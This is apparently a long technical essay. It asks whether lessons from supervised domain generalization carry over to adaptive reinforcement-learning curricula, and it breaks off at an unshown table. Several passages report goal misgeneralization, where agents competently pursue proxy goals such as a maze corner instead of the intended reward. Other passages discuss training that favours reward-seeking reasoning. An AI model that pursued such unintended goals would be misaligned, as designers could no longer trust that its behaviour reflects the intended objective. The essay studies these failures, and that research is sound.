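# Supervised domain generalization and adaptive reinforcement-learning curricula: which lessons carry over

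## The two training settings and the inference from one to the other

Machine-learning systems often have to work in conditions that differ from those of their training, such as a hospital whose patients the developers never saw or a maze with a new layout. Researchers study this problem in two settings. In domain generalization, they train a predictor, such as a classifier that labels photographs, on several known environments so that it works in an unseen one. In reinforcement learning, they train an agent, a program that acts step by step in a world, by strengthening behaviour that earns reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the research on predictors as the more mature of the two. People often draw on that research to guess that an agent trained in enough different worlds will end up with the goal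 its designers intended.

### A classifier and its photographs

Motion-triggered cameras give wildlife biologists far more pictures than they can sort by hand. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a neural network to identify the animals in pictures from ten camera locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. With empty frames removed, it got 19% of pictures wrong at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high. The problem persists, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the same pictures, along with others from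 the Serengeti, to study shifts between whole regions.

Each camera location is an environment, which in classification means one source of data with its own distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for problems of this kind, write the training distribution as a weighted mixture:

P(train) = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the distribution of pictures and labels at the first camera, q₁ is that camera's share of the training data, and so on. The distributions and shares stay fixed while the network learns. In domain generalization, none of the test environments appears in the sum.

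The standard way to train on such a mixture is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The developer pools the data from all environments and adjusts the network to minimize its average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows and camels to show what can go wrong. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another, green predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, and on a beach it doesn't help. The background is a spurious cue, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in some environments but not in others. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, meaning its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. Pooling the pictures discards the record of where each one came from, which a learner would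 need to tell the two kinds of feature apart. A network trained on the pooled pictures may therefore rely on the grass. However, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that carefully tuned ERM did at least as well as methods designed to use that record.

### An agent and its mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its theory with a simulated mouse that moves through a maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. An environment is the world an agent acts in, and in this one the layout of the walls, the mouse's starting position and the cheese's position can all be changed. A level is one setting of all three. The mouse's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its moves. The mouse's return is the total reward it collects in an episode.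 Later rewards are usually discounted, so cheese reached in ten steps counts for more than cheese reached in fifty.

The usual way to train the mouse for many mazes is domain randomization. The developer draws levels from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise its average return over them. This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of ERM on a mixture, with levels in place of photographs and return in place of loss.

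In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. After enough episodes, the mouse can take a short route to the cheese through mazes it has never seen. But if the cheese is near the bottom right, the mouse runs just as skillfully to the top-left corner and stops there.

The agent's training was compatible with two goals. "Go to the cheese" is the true goal, the reward the designer intends. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a different reward that encourages similar behaviour in most training levels. The maze with the moved cheese is a distinguishing level, one where some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal performs badly on the true goal.

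The training pressure against the proxy can be weak. Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, each piece is worth 1, and there is no discounting. A mouse that seeks cheese averages 1.00, while a mouse that seeks the corner averages 0.99, or slightly more if it sometimes stumbles on the cheese along the way. Training that stops slightly short of perfection can settle on either. Doubling the number of mazes leaves the gap at 0.01 if the proportion stays the same. However, regret on a single maze can be much larger than this average gap. Regret is the best return achievable on a maze minus the return the current policy gets there. In a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, a corner-seeker that misses it has a regret of 1, the full return available.

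*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the mouse's kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike training. A mouse that bumps helplessly into unfamiliar walls shows a failure of capability instead. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is under a weighted collection of agents that each optimize some reward and under a weighted collection of policies that optimize nothing. The case counts as goal misgeneralization if the true reward is low and the path is more probable under the optimizing agents. The test uses only behaviour, so it does not require finding a representation of "corner" inside the network.

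### The invariance argument

Langosco and colleagues themselves compare the failure to that of a classifier that uses unreliable features, since both work well in training and break outside it. The resemblance invites an inference. If cows on enough different backgrounds teach a classifier to ignore grass, then cheese in enough different places should teach the mouse to ignore the corner. Spelled out, the argument runs:

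1. Cues that fail in some training environments lose their use to the learner.
2. Training removes what loses its use. *(This premise rests on results from classification.)*
3. Agents train on ever more varied levels.
4. So what remains in the agent is a goal that holds across all of those levels.

A cue that sometimes fails is less useful almost by definition, but how much less depends on how often it fails. A corner that is right 99 times in 100 is still nearly as useful as one that is always right.

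Training agents on ever more varied levels is a real ambition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states the objective as a single policy that earns high expected reward across diverse environments and tasks. But variety in one respect need not bring variety in another. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game whose levels are generated by a program so that agents cannot memorize them. The coin that gave the reward always lay at the far right, and the agents learned to run right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This result gives the argument some direct support from agents, provided that the variation separates the proxy from the reward. New wall layouts would not do this in the mouse example, where the proxy is the corner.

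The inference depends mostly on the premise about removal. Much of the case for that premise comes from prediction, as domain randomization illustrates. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, a standard reference for the technique, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed that a model trained in a varied enough simulator will work in the real world with no further training. They tested this on an object detector, which learned from simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures and then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A robot later used the detector for grasping, but only the detector had been trained, and it was a predictor with a correct answer for every picture.

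*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the condition under which such randomization works. It treats each picture as produced by relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, and averages the loss over both. If the label is independent of the irrelevant properties, minimizing that average encourages predictions that ignore them. Random textures are independent of the label by construction, but the corner is not, because the reward is there in 99 mazes out of 100.

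Some researchers have deliberately applied supervised domain generalization methods to reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues describe work by Sonar and colleagues that adapts invariant risk minimization to policies and improves on a standard algorithm when appearance or dynamics vary. Kirk and colleagues also say that learning from several training levels can be expected to help only if the factors that vary in training are the ones that differ at test time, with values that are not too far apart. This condition is hard to meet for goals, because the designer may not know which proxy to vary.

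The argument also risks circularity. If a mouse trained on a million mazes still runs to the corner, a defender can reply that the mazes were not varied enough. "Enough" then means whatever amount of variation removes the proxy, and the argument predicts nothing. For it to make a prediction, a defender must specify in advance what has to vary and how often.

### Two contrasts that often run together

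Comparisons between the two fields tend to confuse whether the learner is a classifier or an agent with whether the distribution of training environments stays fixed or adapts to the learner. Either kind of learner can be trained on either kind of distribution.

| | Classification | Agent training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed distribution** | ERM: minimize average loss over the pooled data | Domain randomization: maximize average return over levels from a fixed distribution |
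| **Adaptive distribution** | Group reweighting: give more weight to environments where the current error is larger | Unsupervised environment design: adapt the levels to the current policy |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe group reweighting as ERM that increases the weight of environments with larger errors. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a generator creates or selects levels in response to the agent's performance, and the resulting sequence of levels is an adaptive curriculum. Two UED methods, PAIRED (2020) and ACCEL (2022), look for levels with high regret. If the agent is a mouse that heads for the corner of a maze, those levels are mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

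An ERM classifier and a UED agent differ both in the type of learning and in whether training is adaptive. If the classifier keeps its spurious cue and the agent loses its proxy, the reason could be the adaptive levels, and a classifier with adaptive weights might have done just as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing domain randomization with UED on the same mazes, where they found UED more robust though not immune. Their result is evidence about adaptation within agent training, but it provides little evidence about whether agents resemble classifiers.

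The two adaptive methods also differ in whether they can create new training data. A generator can build a maze that no one had thought to include, while group reweighting can only change the weights on pictures already collected. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related limit. Under mild technical conditions, a predictor that minimizes the worst error over the training environments is also a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of their errors.

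### Where agent training departs from classification

Four differences between the settings bear on whether the inference holds: what selects the environments, what produces the data inside them, what the learner learns, and the order of training.

A classifier's errors don't change where a biologist's cameras are, but a UED generator can choose mazes where the mouse fails. If it does, going to the corner changes from being right 99 times in 100 to being wrong much of the time, and the training pressure against it grows accordingly. This depends on the reward being correct in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in such rare cases.

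A classifier's training photographs are chosen before training begins, whereas the mouse's moves determine which squares it sees. A mouse that always heads for the top left learns little about the bottom right, whatever the levels contain there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent whose success changes its own data. In a small grid world with monsters, an agent trained on episodes of 25 steps had good reason to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps it often destroyed all the monsters, and its short training episodes had prepared it poorly for a world without them. It then collected more shields and fewer of the rewarded apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

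The two settings also differ in what the learner learns. A picture of a cow comes with the right label, but nobody labels the mouse's goal. Training scores behaviour, so all goals that produce the same behaviour on the training levels get the same score. The description "a goal that holds across all levels" may therefore fit other goals besides the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives reasons to expect capable policies to acquire goals that apply over long periods and in unprecedented situations, but treats which goals they acquire as a separate question. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI-safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that training might favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances.

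*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, gives a less reassuring version of the invariance argument. In the model, more diverse training makes an agent more likely to reason about how to obtain reward as such, assuming that this reasoning improves performance on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. If those assumptions hold, varied training would stop the agent from learning to pursue the corner, but the agent could still learn to pursue something other than the cheese.

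The last difference is the order in which training environments appear. ERM shuffles its data, so no environment systematically comes before another. In reinforcement learning, an agent's levels may change as its policy changes, and developers often train in stages. A mouse that spends its first million episodes with the cheese in the corner may end up different from one that meets the same mazes in mixed order. Kirk and colleagues report a finding by Igl and colleagues that the shifting data of reinforcement learning leads policies to learn features that generalize worse, even when training performance is equal. There is less evidence about goals in particular. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect of successive training stages on behaviour in unfamiliar environments as comparatively little known, and examines agents from more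 than 100 training pipelines in over 250 such environments each. *Physics of RL* trains its toy model on all environments in parallel, but reports that some informal trials with a curriculum of increasing difficulty gave broadly similar results.

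## What training on a fixed mixture does to environment-specific cues

The invariance argument holds only if training removes a cue once the cue stops being useful. Classification is well suited to testing this because researchers can build a dataset in which they know exactly how useful each cue is. Arjovsky and colleagues built a widely used one from images of handwritten digits.

### Coloured digits

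The task is to sort digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape, the invariant feature, matches its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured every digit red or green to add a spurious cue. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, where each colour usually goes with the opposite class from the one it went with in training.

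The table shows how often each feature matches the label. The pooled column assumes that the two training environments contribute equally.

| | Training, colour 90% | Training, colour 80% | Pooled training data | Test, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 67.5% | 60% | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour matches | 22.5% | 20% | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape matches | 7.5% | 15% | 11.25% | 67.5% |
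| Neither matches | 2.5% | 5% | 3.75% | 22.5% |
| **Accuracy of following colour** | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| **Accuracy of following shape** | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The most accurate classifier for the pooled training data always follows colour. When shape and colour indicate the same class, following colour gives the same answer as following shape. When they disagree, colour is the better guide, because colour is right and shape wrong in 21.25% of all the pooled pictures, while the reverse is true in 11.25%. This classifier gets 85% right in training and 10% at test.

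Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network came close to this, scoring 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Its training score is a little above the 85% ceiling, probably because it memorized some pictures. It probably also made some use of shape, which would explain why it scored a little above 10% at test.

Colour's reliability falls from 90% in the first training environment to 80% in the second. When the two features disagree, colour is right 75% of the time in the first environment and 57% in the second. Colour is therefore the better guess in both, but a classifier should be less confident in it in the second, and ERM averages over this difference.

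### When averaging removes a cue

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write the best possible result of pooled training as

f(x) = the class k with the highest P(Y = k | X = x)

Here X is the picture, Y is its label, and the probability is computed over the pooled data. The formula has no term for the environment a picture came from. A cue therefore stops affecting the classifier's decisions only if, in the pooled data, it no longer changes the most probable label once the other features are known. How much the cue varies between environments matters only through its effect on the pooled data.

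For the coloured digits, this rule comes down to comparing two numbers. Let *a* be the reliability of shape and *r* the pooled reliability of colour, which is the average of its reliabilities weighted by each environment's share of the data. When the features disagree, colour is the better guess if

r(1 − a) > a(1 − r), which simplifies to r > a

When *a* is 75%, the prediction follows colour if colour's pooled reliability is above 75%, and shape if it is between 25% and 75%. Below 25%, colour becomes useful again, with each colour now indicating the opposite label.

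Adding environments doesn't help if they resemble the existing ones. A thousand environments with reliabilities spread evenly between 80% and 90% have the same pooled reliability, *r*, as the original two. But one environment of a different kind can be enough. If a reversed environment like the test one made up more than about 13% of the pool, *r* would fall below 75% and the best classifier would switch to shape.

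Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained ERM on each pair of the three coloured environments and tested it on the remaining one.

| Colour's reliability in the test environment | In the two training environments | Pooled reliability | Accuracy the rule implies | ERM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 45% | 75% (follow shape) | 72.7% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 50% | 75% (follow shape) | 73.2% |
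| 10% | 90% and 80% | 85% | 10% (follow colour) | 10.0% |

The same method on the same digits ignored colour almost completely in two cases and followed it in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports a similar contrast in experiments that added another environment to the training data and again tested on reversed colour. The usual methods still failed badly when colour in the added environment was 70% reliable, but most of the gap closed when colour there matched the label only about 20% of the time. With the environments pooled in equal shares, colour is 80% reliable in the first case and about 63% in the second, on either side of the 75% threshold.

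The threshold applies to decisions, but the usual loss also depends on confidence. The best pooled classifier adds the evidence from the two features in log-odds. Shape contributes ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 1.10 here, and colour contributes ln(r/(1 − r)). At a pooled reliability of 63%, colour still contributes about 0.55, half as much as shape, so it can affect the network's output even if the decision follows shape whenever the two disagree. Colour's contribution reaches zero only at 50%, where it predicts no better than chance.

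A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the reliability of colour as a cue in training from 50% to 98%. ERM relied increasingly on colour, and its accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed had fallen to 14% by the time reliability reached 98%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% accuracy throughout.

The classification results therefore support a weaker premise for the invariance argument than "training removes cues that sometimes fail". Colour failed in 15% of the pooled pictures, but ERM still relied on it because shape failed in 25%.

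### Why ERM can use a cue it doesn't need

Networks often use the background to identify cows in photographs, even though the animal's shape is enough in most of them. The rule implies instead that they should ignore the background entirely, since it adds nothing to a feature that is always right.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, used deliberately easy tasks to study why such generalization fails. The invariant feature in these tasks determines the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every environment. The spurious cue takes two values and is independent of the invariant feature within each class. They found two mechanisms, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

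Geometric skew concerns which solution fits the training data with the smallest weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Among the linear classifiers that put every training picture on the correct side with a score of at least 1, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights, called the max-margin classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more pictures takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases.

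Now split the pictures into a majority in which the cue matches the label, such as cows on grass and camels on sand, and a minority in which it doesn't. A classifier could learn shape well enough for all the pictures, which takes large weights. Or it could use the background for the majority and learn shape just well enough for the minority, which takes smaller ones. The max-margin classifier does the second. If ρ is the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures, then the weight *w* on the background satisfies

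1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1

If the minority is so small that ρ is 1/16, the background gets a weight of at least 0.5. Reversing the background then lowers a picture's score by at least 1, which eliminates the margin of the pictures nearest the boundary. If the minority is as hard to fit as the full set, ρ is 1 and the background gets no positive weight.

Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Every picture contributes about equally to the first steps, so if the cue matches the label in a fraction *p* of the pictures, its weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when *p* is 90%. Later steps can undo this, but they are small because the loss is small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, even without geometric skew, the cue's influence relative to the invariant feature shrinks only like 1/ln t, where *t* is training time. At that rate, halving the influence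 left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

To isolate this second mechanism in neural networks, they built a dataset in which every picture appeared once with the cue matching the label and once with the cue opposed to it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the opposed ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundary has the widest margin, so this added only statistical skew. Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable when the cue changed, both on digits and on small photographs of objects.

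The proofs also show that a linear classifier on these easy tasks doesn't rely on the cue when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes of failure in harder tasks with deep networks. The pooled-usefulness rule is therefore best read as a condition on the ideal result of training. A classifier will keep using a cue that passes the rule's threshold, but it may also keep using one below the threshold for a long time.

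### Cues the network keeps but could ignore

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned what a bird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, or about 95% of them.

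Kirichenko and colleagues divided the pictures into four groups by bird and background and reported accuracy on the worst group. A network trained with ERM got 73.8% of its worst group right, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Another network, trained without any mismatched pictures, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the normal test pictures and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks could recognize the birds well, but the background overrode what they had learned. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which may have taught them about birds, but the researchers found a similar pattern in networks without such pretraining.

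The last layer of such a network is a simple classifier that weights the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced it with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from every group, and left the earlier layers unchanged.

| Dataset and task | Spurious cue | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
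| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell somewhat, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, since the background does help with typical pictures.

Retraining the last layer appears to help mainly because the new data are balanced across groups. Earlier studies had found that it helped even when the new data seemed as imbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that this came from how networks compress their training examples, but their experiments didn't support that explanation. They found no gain over ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data. Two methods that seemed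 to work without balanced groups turned out to balance them indirectly, in one case by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong. This fits the pooled-usefulness rule. Balanced data make the cue useless on its own, so a new last layer trained on them should give it little weight.

The repair has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label in training, they could not reliably recover the harder feature from the network. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases: ERM learns the invariant features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that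 it could improve performance on the worst group while leaving the classifier susceptible to spurious cues.

"Removing a cue" can therefore mean that training stops a network from using the cue in its decisions, or that it leaves no trace of the cue in the network. The evidence from last-layer retraining supports only the first. The earlier layers still compute the background after retraining, so another last layer trained on lopsided data could make the network use it again.

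### Invariant risk minimization

To use the record of environments that pooling discards, Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM). Its aim is a set of features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. The practical version minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The sum runs over the training environments. Rₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and Φ is the network's output. The first term alone is ordinary ERM. In the second, changing *w* would make all the network's predictions more or less confident. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is zero if a slight change in *w* wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets how heavily to penalize a nonzero slope.

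The penalty targets how confident the network should be, which was the only thing that varied in the coloured digits. A network that follows colour should set its log-odds to 2.20 where colour is 90% reliable and to 1.39 where it is 80% reliable. No single setting suits both environments, so the penalty is positive. A network that follows shape should use 1.10 in both, so its penalty is zero.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, while ERM scored 87.4% and 17.1%. An ERM network that saw only grey digits scored about 73% in both training and test. IRM had lower training accuracy than ERM with colour, but it reached most of the test accuracy achievable without colour.

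Arjovsky and colleagues support IRM with a proof that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, but the proof covers only linear models. It also requires the environments to differ enough from one another, so two random halves of one dataset wouldn't count as two environments. The number of environments required grows with the size of the model's representation. In their experiments two or three were often enough, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

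Later tests were less favourable to IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM failed on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the invariant feature and the digit was the spurious one. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculated that, when colours change at test, the worst-case error rate is about 95% for ERM, 90% for group reweighting and 65% for IRM. Even IRM, the best of the three, did worse than guessing, which would have an error rate of 50%.

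### DomainBed and the tie

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization and tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them fairly. Its first version included seven image datasets, among them the coloured digits and the camera-trap wildlife photographs, and nine methods, among them ERM and IRM. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

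Each run produces many candidate networks, and someone has to choose one without knowing how it will do in the unseen environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for this choice:

- Pick the network with the best accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time, and pick the settings that do best on the one left out.
- Pick the network that does best on held-out pictures from the test environment. They call this an oracle, because a developer would not normally have such pictures.

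Under the first rule, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven collections, and the other eight methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. The scores differed under the other two rules, but no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three.

This was strong evidence that many published gains over ERM had come from weak baselines. It also showed that good ordinary practice, such as larger networks and careful tuning, helps in unseen environments. That practice included data augmentation. Except on the digit datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped the training images, shifted their colours and turned some grey. They describe this as a way to remove features, and the pooled-usefulness rule suggests why, since random colour changes make colour a worse guide to the label.

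On the coloured digits with colour reversed at test, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% under the first selection rule, which is the score of a classifier that uses only colour. The methods tied because they all relied on colour, so the tie doesn't show that they had discarded their cues.

The selection rule helps to explain why IRM failed in those experiments. On held-out pictures from the training environments, a network that follows colour gets 85% and one that follows shape gets 75%, so the rule favours the network that follows colour whenever both are available. With the oracle rule, IRM scored 65.2% on reversed colour and ERM scored 30.0%, but their overall averages under that rule were nearly equal, at 69.2% and 68.9%.

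Nagarajan and colleagues interpret the tie similarly. They argue that ERM still has failures despite the tie, and that a method substantially better than ERM may not exist yet. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) add that standard evaluations don't reveal why the methods perform poorly, and propose splitting the error into components.

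Zhu and colleagues offer a more general explanation. In most of the standard picture collections, one classifier is close to the best in every environment. For example, "dog" is the right label for both a photograph and a sketch of a dog. Ignoring the environment then loses little accuracy, and pooled ERM is hard to beat. They prove that pooled ERM falls short when the best classifier changes between environments and the learner has information about which one it is in. The coloured digits are an example. A classifier given the information that the colour cue is reversed at test could reverse its use of colour and get 90%, more than shape alone allows. Without that information, ignoring colour is safer.

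### Stronger baselines and harder tests

The scores from 2020 are now out of date. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved ERM without using environment labels. They trained for longer, put the validation pictures back into the training set, averaged the network's weights during training and started from better pretrained networks. On five of the DomainBed collections, average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.9% for a standard network and from 61.1% to 78.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The transformer's accuracy on the camera-trap pictures rose from 35.3% to 67.4%.

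The coloured digits were not among the five collections, so these gains don't show whether the better networks rely less on harmful cues. Much of the improvement may come from pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues note that a network's pretraining pictures can resemble the test environment more than the training environments do, and several of their changes preserve what the network learned in pretraining. In a comparison on art, cartoons, photographs and sketches in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), OpenCLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, averaged 97.0% with no further training, while ERM averaged 85.2%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights may leak information about the supposedly unseen test environment, in which case a high score can mean that the environment was not really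 new.

Other researchers doubt that the benchmarks test for reliance on spurious cues. If networks rely on cues that fail at test, higher accuracy in the training environments should sometimes go with lower accuracy elsewhere. On popular benchmarks, however, the two usually rise together, and ERM often performs best. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute both patterns to test environments that don't change the cues in a way that hurts accuracy. ERM's success on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how it would perform if the cues did change in that way.

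Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that averages may hide harmful changes. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of related pictures on which networks with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search for such groups will usually turn some up, so their size and the similarity of their pictures are stronger evidence than their existence.

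ERM still has trouble on datasets built around a harmful cue. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports results for a pretrained network on three such datasets. ERM's accuracy on the worst group was 13 to 21 points below its average accuracy. A method that generated randomized variants of the images and gave extra weight to the worst groups cut the gap to between 1 and 7 points.

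The methods also no longer all perform about equally on such data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most existing methods did poorly on three tests with spurious cues, and that some did worse than ERM. Methods that make features look alike across environments can match the backgrounds instead of the objects. The paper's own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but by only 6.6 on coloured digits. It used some unlabelled pictures from the test environment, which domain generalization doesn't allow.

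Scale alone had not stopped models from relying on spurious cues by mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions where such a cue could mislead them, and the best model scored 37.9%. This is evidence that models can still rely on these cues after broad pretraining, but stronger models have appeared since, so the score may not reflect how often current models are misled.

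## How a generator picks levels where the agent fails

A model trained with ERM keeps using a cue as long as the cue helps on average over a fixed mixture of environments. Adaptive methods such as UED change the mixture during training, so the learner trains more on whatever it currently gets wrong.

### Group DRO

The closest supervised relative of UED is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a form of group reweighting. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied it in large neural networks. The developer sorts the training examples into groups, and training tries to make the largest of the groups' average losses as small as possible. Each group g has a weight q(g), and the weights add up to 1. Every training step has four parts:

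1. Draw a group g and one of its examples, and compute the network's loss on that example.
2. Multiply q(g) by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q(g).

If the loss on a group stays high, the group's weight grows, and later adjustments favour it more.

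How much this helps depends on how the developer defines the groups. With the coloured digits, treating each training environment as a group wouldn't help. Whatever the weights, colour's pooled reliability stays between 80% and 90%, above shape's 75%, so the best classifier still relies on colour.

Sagawa and colleagues form groups from combinations of label and cue instead. In Waterbirds, the smallest group contains 56 training pictures, all of water birds on land. A classifier that relies on the background fails on that group, so the group's weight rises. But someone has to identify the cue in advance and record it for every training picture.

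The table shows accuracy on the worst group of the test data.

| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, both ERM and group DRO fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. This left almost no loss in any group, so the group weights had little effect. Stopping early kept the networks from fitting every example, so doing better on some groups meant doing worse on others. ERM then did poorly on the rare groups, and group DRO did better on them.

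On the image datasets, much of group DRO's benefit comes from balancing the groups, which doesn't require adaptive weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with networks trained by sampling every group equally often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO, and CelebA showed a similar pattern. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, at 64.8% against 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. They also constructed a small example in which group DRO has a solution that no fixed weighting would select. Adaptive weights can therefore outperform a well-chosen fixed mixture, though not always by much.

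Group DRO has trouble with noisy groups because its update rule gives more weight to groups with higher loss. Suppose a quarter of one group's labels are wrong at random in a two-class task. Unless the network memorizes the wrong labels, its average loss on that group can't fall below about 0.56, however well it learns the task. If its loss on a clean group is 0.1 and η is 0.01, the noisy group's weight grows about a hundredfold relative to the clean group's after training has drawn each group 1,000 times. Training then concentrates on errors it can't correct and largely ignores the clean group until the loss there is as high as on the noisy one.

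### Four rules for choosing a level

Besides being able to create new levels, UED differs from group DRO in how it chooses what to train on. The best-known UED methods look for high regret instead of high loss. For a policy π on a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that level. The subtraction removes the part of a poor result that no policy could improve. If walls completely surround the cheese, the mouse's return is 0, but so is the best achievable return. The regret is 0, and a generator that seeks regret gains nothing by building the maze.

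The table compares four rules on four mazes, under the assumption that a success earns the best return the maze allows and a failure earns nothing. The current return is therefore the best return times the success rate, p. Bold marks each rule's choice.

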